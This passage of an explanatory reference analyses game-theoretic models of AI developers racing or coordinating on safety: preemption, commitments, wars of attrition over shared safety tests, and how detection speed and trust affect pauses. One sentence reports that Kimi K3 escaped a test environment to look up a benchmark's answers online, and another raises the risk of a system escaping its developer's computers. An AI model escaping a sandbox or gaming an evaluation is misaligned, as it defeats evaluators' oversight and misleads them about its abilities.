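Even a small doubt about the rival therefore makes the size of the catastrophe matter, though at 90% it matters much less than it should. Tan defends the premise by distinguishing the model from that of Abraham and colleagues, in which the players choose their pace before the race begins. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. But the players' belief may be wrong.

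A rival that is sure to release might still do so later, after more safety work. If that work raises the probability that its system is safe from 0.8 to 0.9, waiting halves the risk of catastrophe. The release threshold then becomes 2.5 for a loss of 10 and 6.25 for a loss of 40, the same as with a 50% chance that the rival doesn't release at all.

The effect reverses if a player thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose the player thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.75 chance. For a loss of 10, the release threshold falls to about 0.6. For a loss of 40, the player would release even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their companies' speed. If each player thinks it is the safer one, both hurry, even though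 at least one of them is wrong.

A rival's choice may also depend on the developer's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual case for racing, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that estimates *r* from its rival's behaviour during a race will overestimate how likely the rival is to release after the developer has held back. In some models, danger does lead to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, equally advanced firms both pause while they are only slightly ahead of safety knowledge.

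The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 are weak evidence on this, because nobody can tell what either company would have done if the other had acted differently. Still, if a rival sometimes delays for safety reasons, its release is not certain.

### A commitment that slows rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models both the pressure to race and a way for one firm to reduce it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed.

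Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the university's summary of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's argument is similar, but here rivals adjust their pace. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

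The payoffs from the first table in this reference show how a developer can gain by limiting its own choices. Suppose one developer has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and its rival has those of the coordination game, perhaps because the rival is more worried about the danger. The first developer holds out whatever its rival does. The rival expects this and also holds out, so the first developer gets 5 and the rival gets 3. If the first developer could bind itself to adopt the safety measure, the rival would adopt it too, and each would get 6.

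An announcement would not be enough, because the rival knows that once it has adopted, the first developer could get 7 by going back on its word. The commitment also helps only if the rival responds by adopting. If both developers have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the rival still won't adopt, and the committed developer gets 3 instead of 5.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but does not always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe because the firms put enough of them into safety. How cautious a developer can be may therefore depend on how many competitors it has.

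### What the first adopter loses

A developer that adopts a safety measure before its rivals may lose time, performance or customers. Choi and colleagues' model probably overstates how much a firm loses by delaying, because a firm that waits in it sells nothing in the meantime. A real developer that holds back its newest AI model can keep selling the previous one. It still loses customers who switch to a rival's better model, and some won't return if switching is a nuisance.

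In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot measured how much performance it lost by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement in hacking ability, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3 was.

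The cuts don't seem to have made K3.1 Pro uncompetitive at ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3, which could hide a loss from the cuts, so a coding score for the version without them would be better evidence.

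Moonshot's restraint also shows that a safety measure's value depends on what rivals do. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, and Kimi scores lower only because of the cuts. Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it succeeded relative to this rival. But an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts would protect the public more if DeepSeek made them too.

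None of these scores measures how customers responded. Security companies that test their clients' defences may prefer a model with more hacking ability, while a bank may prefer a supplier that has thought about misuse. Such security companies are probably a much smaller market than the buyers of coding assistants, so a developer that adopted this measure alone would lose few customers. Slower development, by contrast, makes a model less attractive to nearly every customer.

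Moonshot also acted under outside pressure. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, had also examined the model's hacking skills. A company in that position may adopt a safety measure to avoid trouble with governments even if no customer pays more for it.

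### What the first adopter gains

A developer that adopts first may attract staff as well as customers who value safety, since some researchers evidently care enough about safety to change employers over it. Choi and colleagues mention that former OpenAI employees who were dissatisfied with its handling of safety founded Anthropic. Tan notes that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of AGI, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

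A reputation for safety also raises staff expectations. Choi and colleagues quote the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". These few visible departures can't show how much adopting a measure first lowers a developer's hiring costs or improves its hiring.

Influence over standards is another possible reward. Rivals or regulators may well copy the first workable test for a dangerous capability, and whoever designed it will already have paid for the equipment and learned the procedure. According to Tan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has argued that the company needs to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. On that view, the reward for safety leadership depends on keeping up in capability, so seeking that reward can justify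 more speed as well as more care.

If only the first adopter gets the reward, preemption favours safety. Suppose a measure costs 20 today and becomes 2 cheaper each month, and the first developer to adopt it gains 12 in reputation and new staff. A developer without a rival would wait until the cost was well below 12. With a rival, each tries to adopt just before the other, so one of them adopts after four months, when the cost has fallen to 12 and equals the reward for being first.

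In the example, the leader ends up with no extra profit, even though the reward was real and brought adoption forward. So finding that careful developers are no more profitable than careless ones would not prove that customers and staff ignore safety.

The incentive reverses if later adopters can copy the measure for much less than the first adopter spent developing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's launch post as unusually frank about how the company measured and reduced its model's ability to write exploits, so a rival that reads it can skip some of the work. Suppose a measure is worth 15 to each developer that adopts it. The first spends 20 developing it and gains 12 in reputation, for a net gain of 7. The second copies the method for 5, for a net gain of 10. Each would adopt the measure even if it had to go first, but would gain 3 more by going second.

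## Waiting for a rival to give in first

If going second is better for a developer than going first, as in the last example, each developer has a reason to leave the first step to the other. But neither benefits from the measure until one of them adopts it, so they are in a war of attrition.

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 as a model of fights between animals. Two animals want the same prize, such as food or territory, and the one that stays longer gets it. According to *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985), the fight in Maynard Smith's equilibrium uses up the full value of the prize on average, so neither animal gains by competing. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, applied the idea to public goods, which benefit a whole group once somebody provides them. Whoever gives in first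 provides the good, and those who hold out benefit without contributing.

A published test for a dangerous capability is the safety measure that best fits this model (last column of the first table).

### How long equal developers wait

Suppose that two developers each lose 2 per month while there is no test, and that building and publishing one costs 12. A developer without a rival would pay immediately, because six months of waiting would cost as much as the test. A developer with a rival might avoid paying if the rival publishes a test first.

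Let λ be the hazard rate at which the rival pays, *c* the monthly cost of delay and *k* the cost of the test. Waiting for a short time *dt* costs the developer *c* × *dt* and gives it a chance of λ × *dt* to save *k*. If λ*k* is greater than *c*, it is better to wait, and if λ*k* is smaller, it is better to pay now. The developer is willing to leave its timing to chance only if the two are equal, which means

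λ = *c*/*k*

The same holds for the rival, so in the symmetric equilibrium each pays at a rate of 2/12, or one sixth, per month. Together they pay at a rate of one third per month, so the expected wait is three months. The chance that they still have no test after six months is 14%.

Over three months, each developer loses 6. It also has an even chance of being the one that pays 12, so its total expected loss is 12, the same as if it had paid on the first day. The loss from delay cancels the expected gain from a free test. If the two had drawn lots at the start, each would have lost only 6 on average.

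A higher cost of delay does not make the developers worse off in this equilibrium. If the monthly loss doubles to 4, the expected wait halves and each developer still loses 12. A cheaper test reduces both the wait and the loss. Harm to outsiders has no effect on the wait, because *c* includes only what the developer loses. If the public loses another 16 per month, it loses 48 over a three-month wait, four times the price of the test.

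With more than two developers, the rates of each developer's rivals must add up to *c*/*k*. Each of *n* developers therefore gives in at a rate of *c*/[(*n* − 1)*k*], and the expected wait until the first one does is (*n* − 1)*k*/(*nc*). In *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, Wang (2022) generalizes this result to unequal players. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Developers | Rate at which each pays, per month | Expected wait | Expected loss of all developers together |
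|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 months | 24 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4 months | 36 |
| 5 | 1/24 | 4.8 months | 60 |

The average wait never exceeds six months, however many developers there are. But the waste grows with the number of developers, because a single payment of 12 on the first day would have been enough in every row.

Discounting has little effect on the wait over such short periods. A discount rate of 1% a month lengthens the wait for two developers from 3 months to about 3.2, by the formula in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019).

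### When one developer pays at once

The game has other equilibria, in which neither developer waits. If one developer is certain that the other will hold out for more than six months, it does best to pay immediately, losing 12 while the other loses nothing. The developer that pays is no worse off than in the symmetric equilibrium, where it also loses 12 on average, and its rival is much better off.

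A threat to hold out that long can be credible, even though carrying it out would hurt the person making it. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) explain why in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*. If everybody expects a particular person to volunteer at any moment, nobody else ever has a reason to step in, even after a delay, so that person gains nothing by waiting. If the game can go on forever, anybody in the group can be in this position, including the person for whom volunteering is most burdensome.

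So expectations alone can decide who gives in. Nalebuff and Riley found that even a visible difference that doesn't affect what either side stands to gain or lose, such as colour in two groups of birds, can make one side aggressive and the other passive. A developer with a reputation for caring about safety could end up building most of the common tests just because its rivals expect it to.

### Why the wrong developer may pay

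When costs differ, the equilibrium with random timing oddly makes the developer with the higher cost more likely to build the test. Suppose developer A can build it for 6 and developer B for 12, and both know this. A is willing to wait only if B builds at a rate of 2/6, or one third, per month. B is willing to wait only if A builds at a rate of 2/12, or one sixth, per month. B therefore builds at twice A's rate and ends up building the test two thirds of the time, although A could do it for half the price.

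This happens because each developer's rate has to keep the other one indifferent. Wang shows the same effect in a shrinking market with room for only two of its three firms. The most efficient firm, which loses the least while all three stay, has a 52% chance of being the one that leaves, compared with 14% for the least efficient.

This equilibrium is hard to believe as a prediction about real companies. Each developer is indifferent between all its waiting times, so it has no reason to choose the rate that keeps its rival indifferent. With three or more players, the equilibrium may not exist. If two developers can build the test for 12 and a third can build it for less than 6, the third loses more from each month of waiting than it can expect to save, so it builds the test at once.

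### How the cheapest developer comes to pay

A deadline can make the outcome more sensible. Suppose a government will publish its own test after a year, so a developer's test is useful only until then. B would pay only while at least six months remain, but A would still pay with three months left. If nobody has paid by month six, A knows that B never will, so A pays then. Shortly before month six, B would therefore rather wait a few more days for A than pay 12. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to wait for B during those days. The same argument applies to each earlier date, so A pays on the first day.

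Bilodeau and Slivinski proved that in a game of this kind, the player for whom volunteering stays profitable longest volunteers at once. Other things being equal, this is the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, or the one who will enjoy the benefit for longest. They expect professors close to retirement to be less likely to chair their department. By the same logic, a developer that may run out of money within the year has less reason to build a test than one with a secure future.

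Private information can also lead the developer with the lowest cost of adopting a safety measure to go first, even without a deadline. In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, as Bilodeau and Slivinski describe it, each person knows only their own cost of providing the good. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers first.

Suppose each developer knows its own cost, and knows only that its rival's is somewhere between 6 and 18, with every value equally likely. When developers with a cost of *k* are about to pay, a rival that is still waiting must have a cost above *k*. The chance that its cost lies within the next small step *dk* is *dk*/(18 − *k*). Waiting for such a rival to pay takes a time *dt*, which costs 2 × *dt*, so in equilibrium

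2 × *dt* = *k* × *dk*/(18 − *k*)

Adding up these steps from the lowest cost gives each developer's planned wait. A developer with a cost of 6 pays at once, one with a cost of 9 waits up to 1.1 months, one with a cost of 12 up to 3.2 months, and one with a cost of 15 up to 8 months. The developer with the lower cost always pays. The expected time until somebody pays is 2.5 months, slightly less than when both developers have a known cost of 12. A developer with a cost of 12 now loses 10.5 on average instead of 12, because its rival may have a lower cost and pay first.

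*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) extended this to contests in which several firms have to give in. If a firm stops losing money once it gives in, all but one of the required number give in immediately. These are the firms that value the prize least, even though no firm knows how much the others value it. If every firm keeps losing money until enough have given in, as when an industry is waiting for a technical standard, when each gives in does not depend on how many have to. The second case is closer to a shared danger, since a developer that has adopted safety measures remains exposed until enough others have too.

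Equilibria that rest on expectations persist even when players have private information. Nalebuff and Riley found a range of them, from ones in which the sides are evenly matched to ones in which one side almost always wins. But they also found that only one equilibrium remains if each player has some chance of never giving in, and that it is symmetric when the players look alike.

Kambe studied a similar uncertainty, in which some members of a group may be unable to volunteer and can't prove it. Developers may well be in this position, since a rival that hasn't built a test may be holding out or may lack the staff. The equilibrium is again unique. Players with lower costs and larger gains tend to volunteer sooner, while others may only wait for them at first. Adding a player raises the chance that somebody volunteers at the very beginning. So the longer waits in the table above depend on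 the developers being equal and on everyone knowing that all of them can volunteer.

A developer might also avoid learning its own cost. In *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (2011), players can find out what volunteering would cost them before the waiting starts, and after a time limit one of them may be picked at random. At most one player finds out in equilibrium if the limit is short, but finding out is always better if it is long. A short deadline followed by a random choice could therefore leave developers without the cost information needed to tell which of them should build the test.

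### What people do in laboratory contests

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, ran 3,800 contests with nearly 200 participants. In each of 20 rounds, the computer paired the participants and gave each a private cost. Both started in a market where they earned 100 points per second, and if one left for good, the other earned 400. In half of the sessions, participants paid their private cost every second they stayed. In the other half, they gave up the same amount, which they could have earned outside the market. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second.

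In the second half of the sessions, the higher-cost participant left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost participant in 18%. The remaining rounds ended before either participant left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost participant almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero.

Participants also left sooner when costs came from a wider range, which made it more likely that their rival could stay forever without losing anything. This suggests that a developer may give in earlier if it suspects its rival never will.

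In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) found that participants waited less time than the theory predicts. Pairs competed for a prize of 100, and each participant had a private cost per second, between 2.2 and 4.4 in the main comparison. Participants who watched their costs rise on a screen held out for about 18% less time than predicted, and total spending was 21% below the prediction. When participants had to set a limit in advance, their limits were only about 8% below the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance.

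The participants did not move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds. Secret cooperation is an unlikely explanation, because they behaved the same way when they had a new partner every round. Dislike of risk is a better candidate, because Hörisch and Kirchkamp's calculations show that people who dislike risk should give in earlier.

Groups with full information did much worse at choosing a volunteer. In *Volunteering a Public Service*, Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2001) tested the prediction, reached by reasoning backwards from a deadline, that one particular player should volunteer immediately. Each group had three players, who knew one another's costs. According to Oprea and colleagues, the predicted player volunteered only 41% of the time, not far above the one third expected by chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that participants could not predict what the others would do and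 made the best choice they could given that uncertainty.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp count this experiment among those in which people held out too long. But the theory predicted no wait at all, so any mistake about timing could only make the wait longer. In the two experiments with private costs, where the theory predicts some waiting, people waited about as long as predicted or somewhat less. The private-cost contests may also be easier to play well, because participants only need to know that they should leave sooner if staying is expensive, while the other experiment required three people to follow the same chain of reasoning.

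Developers will need more than one test, so they could also take turns. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* reports an experiment in which pairs faced the same choice repeatedly. When both players had the same cost of volunteering, taking turns was the most common pattern. When costs differed, the player with the lower cost volunteered more often. Taking turns may be harder for AI companies, because there are more than two of them and they may disagree about whether one company's test is worth as much as another's.

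### Where the model does not fit

A developer has no reason to wait for its rival to adopt a safety measure first if the adopter keeps most of the benefit, as with a test that stops a coding assistant from deleting files. It would lose some of that benefit every month it waited, without saving anything.

A reward for going first also weakens the incentive to wait. If the first developer to publish a test gains 6 in reputation, holding out saves it 6 instead of 12. The expected wait for two developers then falls from 3 months to 1.5. If the reward is larger than 12, both want to go first and the contest becomes a race. Bilodeau and Slivinski mention a similar change when people care who does the job. For example, somebody may run for department chair just to keep a colleague out. A developer might likewise publish a test to stop a rival from setting the industry's standard.

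Other measures, such as Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material, achieve much less unless every developer adopts them, so developers face a coordination problem instead.

The model also requires waiting to harm the players, but a developer that puts off a safety measure often saves money every month. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) analyses a contest in which waiting is profitable. In it, two shops still have old stock when the price of new stock rises. Each can go on selling at the old price. If one raises its price first, the other gains customers but may run out of goods and disappoint them, so there is a penalty for moving last.

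A developer that keeps releasing models while its rival slows down for more testing is in a similar position. It gains customers, and the penalty for being last might be an accident or a harsh response from regulators. But the comparison is loose, because the shops stop waiting when their stock runs low, and a developer may have no such limit. Without a limit or a penalty, a developer that profits from waiting has no reason to give in.

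Finally, each player has to see when the other gives in. Everyone can see a published test, but a rival may not learn for months that a developer has paused a training run.

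## How detection speed and trust decide whether rivals stop

A developer that stops work on a dangerous technology is still exposed to what its rival does. It gains far more if the rival stops too. Whether the rival stops depends on detection speed, which is how quickly the rival learns that the developer has stopped, and on trust, which is the probability that the rival is willing to reciprocate.

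At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such coordination is hard.

In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built. In the version used here, α and β are the effects on a firm's profit of its own progress and its rival's, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

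### When rivals see a stop at once

When a firm continues for a short time *dt* after its rival has stopped, it raises all its future profits by a fraction α × *dt* but loses them all with probability λ × *dt*, where λ is the hazard rate. If the hazard rate grows as the technology advances, the firm stops when λ reaches α.

Suppose both firms are still active when λ reaches α. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it is now the only active firm. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. A firm that continued could earn at most what it would earn if its rival stood still, and even that would not be worth the risk, so neither firm goes past this point. The argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and face the same choice, down to the last firm.

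A definite stopping point can still be unsafe. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and the hazard rate starts at 0.05 and doubles every time unit. Both firms stop when it reaches 0.5, after about 3.3 time units. But when both advance, their profits grow only at α − β, or 0.25, so both would do better to stop one time unit earlier, when the hazard rate reaches 0.25. Stopping then would reduce the chance of a disaster before they stop from 48% to 25%.

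### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose instead that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The detection rate ω is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has recently stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh's example uses a discount rate *r* of 0.1, a constant hazard rate of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. These values violate one of the paper's conditions, that *r* exceed α − β, but the payoffs are still finite because the hazard rate is so high. The hazard rate also exceeds α, so with instant detection both firms would stop immediately. The table gives a firm's expected payoff as a multiple of its current profit per time unit.

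| What happens | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops and the rival never notices | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first starts out in the last row and moves to the first if the news reaches its rival before disaster strikes. Its expected payoff is

0.74 + [ω/(ω + *r* + λ + β)] × (10 − 0.74)

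where the fraction in square brackets is the chance that the news arrives in time, reduced for discounting and for the profit lost to the rival in the meantime. Stopping first is better than racing forever if this payoff is above 1.18, which requires a detection rate above

*r*α/(λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5)/0.75 = 1/15

Stopping first is therefore worthwhile up to an average delay of 15 time units, even though a disaster arrives after one time unit on average while anybody is racing. At that delay, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. The firm still prefers that chance to racing because its payoff if both stop is more than eight times its payoff from a race.

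If the detection rate is below 1/15, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm expects its rival to continue until the rival learns that it has stopped, and that would take too long to make stopping worthwhile. Both firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium, so an endless race is not inevitable. Above 1/15, every equilibrium in the example ends the race at some point.

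The minimum detection rate is lower when the technology is more dangerous. With a hazard rate of 2, it is 1/35. The example requires λ to be above α, so the minimum is always below *r*α/β, which is 0.2 here. If a time unit is a year, two firms that fully trusted each other would therefore not race forever as long as the average delay in detecting a pause was under five years. A rival would probably learn of a real pause much sooner.

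Even when detection is fast, each firm has a reason to delay, because it would rather stop second and keep developing for a while after its rival has stopped. At a detection rate of 1, the payoff is 4.7 for stopping first and 6.9 for stopping second, so the firms are in a war of attrition. At a rate of 10, the payoffs are 8.9 and 9.5. The gain from stopping second is smaller, but each moment of joint delay lowers the firms' payoffs as much as before, so they stop sooner. Once detection is fast, the expected delay is roughly proportional to the average time a firm takes to detect that its rival has stopped.

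### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop after seeing it stop. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival never stops. They measure trust as odds, the probability that the rival is willing to stop divided by the probability that it is not. Odds of 0.09 mean about an 8.3% chance that the rival is willing to stop.

Two firms willing to stop can coordinate in two ways. Both can stop at an expected moment without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out.

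Stopping together fails if a firm would rather continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting for proof protects the firm from being the only one that stops, but adds some danger if the rival has stopped. Stopping one after the other fails if neither firm will risk going first. The rival may be unwilling to follow, and even a willing rival may learn too late that the first firm has stopped.

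When trust is low, neither way works and every equilibrium is an endless race. With a medium level of trust, willing firms can stop together, but neither would go first if it expected the other to race. Immediate stopping and endless racing are then both equilibria. When trust is high, a firm would rather go first than race forever, so an endless race can't be what both firms expect. The chance that two willing firms nevertheless race forever is at most

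(threshold odds/actual odds)²

where the threshold is the lowest odds at which a firm would go first. With a trust of 50%, for instance, the actual odds are 1. The chance is then at most about 12% at a detection rate of 0.3 and 0.5% at a rate of 3.

### Why faster detection can first hurt and then help

Faster detection makes going first less risky, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof. The next table shows both effects in the same example at odds of 0.09. A willing rival is assumed to stop now in the "stop together" and "wait for proof" columns, and to stop only once it sees a stop in the "stop first" and "never stop" columns.

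| Detection rate | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

At a detection rate of 0.3, proof takes so long to arrive that a firm does better to stop together with its rival than to wait for proof. At a rate of 1, waiting is better, so both firms wait for proof that never arrives. Neither goes first, because that is still worse than racing, and the race continues. At a rate of 3, going first is better than racing forever because a willing rival would respond quickly.

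At these odds, coordination breaks down when the detection rate passes about 0.43 (an average delay of 2.3 time units) and becomes possible again at about 1.79 (an average delay of 0.56). The coordination that returns is less reliable and takes a different form, in which one firm stops and the other follows. At a detection rate of 3, the chance that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 66%, and even with instant detection it could be 30%.

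This reversal happens only in a narrow range of trust, from about 7% to 12% in the example by the paper's formulas. Above that range, faster detection never makes an endless race the only equilibrium. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the range is about 34% to 42%, because racing is less dangerous and a firm needs more trust before it will stop.

In the model, disaster is certain if either firm is unwilling to stop, whatever the other does. If each firm's 8.3% trust in the other is accurate, the chance that both are willing is 0.7%, so detection speed hardly affects the outcome. Even if trust is 50% and accurate, there is a 75% chance that at least one firm is unwilling. Faster detection can therefore save two willing firms that underestimate each other's willingness, but it can't prevent disaster if either is unwilling.

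### Slowing down while safety research advances

In practice, pauses are rarely permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for a definite stopping point would no longer hold if firms could resume. The threat of a renewed race could keep both firms racing past that point, or it could persuade them to stop earlier.

In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume development after a pause. The danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed rate *g*. If the leader is already ahead, a pause doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up. The firms avoid all risk if they pace development, meaning they advance no faster than safety knowledge.

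The two thresholds given earlier for this model, 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, divide the range of the effective hazard into three regions. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would cause the same loss in a race starting at the safety limit as the actual rate, which may rise. The results apply to equilibria in which firms respond only to the current positions of both firms and of safety research.

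Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. A firm that races from a tie can never fall behind, and its rival can't make the race more dangerous, so the firm is guaranteed at least the payoff of a joint race. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, one of the firms will always start racing.

Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The paper gives an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which one firm is exactly level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If the firm races, its payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If the firm slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396, so it won't slow down for a rival that always races.

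However, the loss is only 1.5%. If the rival joined the leader in pacing instead, the leader would get about 0.370 under the paper's formulas. A leader that plans to resume racing if the rival doesn't join it should therefore try slowing down if its trust is above about 17%. It loses little by trying because it gives up only a small lead and can start racing again.

Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium. Constant racing is not, because a leader that is level with safety research would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never stopped racing. There would be no danger until the rival caught up, and that period of safety would be worth more to the leader than the lead it lost.

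Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If *g* rises from ½ to 0.9, the two thresholds fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. But it also makes racing less dangerous, because firms pull ahead of safety research more slowly, which lowers the effective hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the lower thresholds matter at least as much as the lower hazard. They also find that if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety research, more patient firms are easier to keep pacing, because they care more about dangers late in a race.

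Better safety research may still not rule out a race. Suppose the hazard rate rises in proportion to the leader's distance ahead of safety knowledge. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rate rises by less than 4 per unit of distance, however close *g* comes to the firms' top speed. Safety research that nearly keeps up reduces both what firms lose by pacing and the danger of racing, so firms may still need some way to coordinate.

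### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may not know how advanced their models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, rivals can't see it, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

Suppose both firms have promised to advance only as fast as safety research, and each will race if it catches the other breaking the promise. A firm that secretly races at top speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival can notice. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap. A longer detection lag *L* makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting.

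Whether hidden progress prevents pacing depends on the effective hazard. Below the lower threshold, firms won't pace even with a very short lag. At or above the upper threshold, they can pace with any lag. Between the two, if the hazard rate never rises above the upper threshold, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag. The paper's formulas give the following limits for the α, β, *g* and discount rate used in the slowdown example, with a constant hazard rate whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

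| Hazard rate | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

A racing firm's progress would raise its profit by 70% in a lag of about 0.27 if its rival made no progress. I would not convert this lag into months for a real company, because a discount rate of 3 makes the firms in the example extremely impatient. But a moderately dangerous technology requires more openness about unreleased models than a very dangerous one.

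A firm might therefore gain by letting outsiders see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, in the company. This would shorten or remove the lag. Their model probably understates the risk from hidden systems, because they assume an internal system is harmless until it is deployed. A system that could escape from the company's own computers would be dangerous before then.

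Roussel and colleagues recall Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because teams in a close race skimp on safety. But those teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they know to punish a rival that speeds up or follow one that slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information is valuable because rivals can respond in these ways.

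Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can encourage firms to wait for proof, as in the example with odds of 0.09. Seeing a rival's capabilities earlier has a different effect, because it makes it harder to cheat on a pace that both firms are already keeping.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to release first. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict this. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard makes it easier to coordinate a stop, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough effective hazard rules out constant racing.

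Tan's model and *Racing to Ruin* reach different conclusions because they differ on whether a player can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival will release anyway. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops may lead its rival to stop, and once both have stopped the danger is gone.

If the rival does not respond, *Racing to Ruin* reaches the same conclusion as Tan's model. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets a payoff of 1/(*r* + λ + β), while a firm that races gets 1/(*r* + λ − α + β), which is higher for every value of the hazard rate λ. Raising the hazard rate from 1 to 10 lowers both payoffs to about 0.1, but racing is still slightly better. Greater danger therefore deters a firm from racing only if its restraint might change what its rival does.

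In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the most advanced system, so a leader can also reduce the danger by slowing down, even if its rival does not respond. This reduction lasts at least until the rival catches up. Tan's model has no such period, because the rival can already release a system that could cause the catastrophe.

Whether rivals stop also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms stop. The firms can't escape the danger they have already created, so they have a reason to stop only if continuing would increase it. A constant hazard would not restrain them, however severe it was. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage even prolongs the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh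 call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

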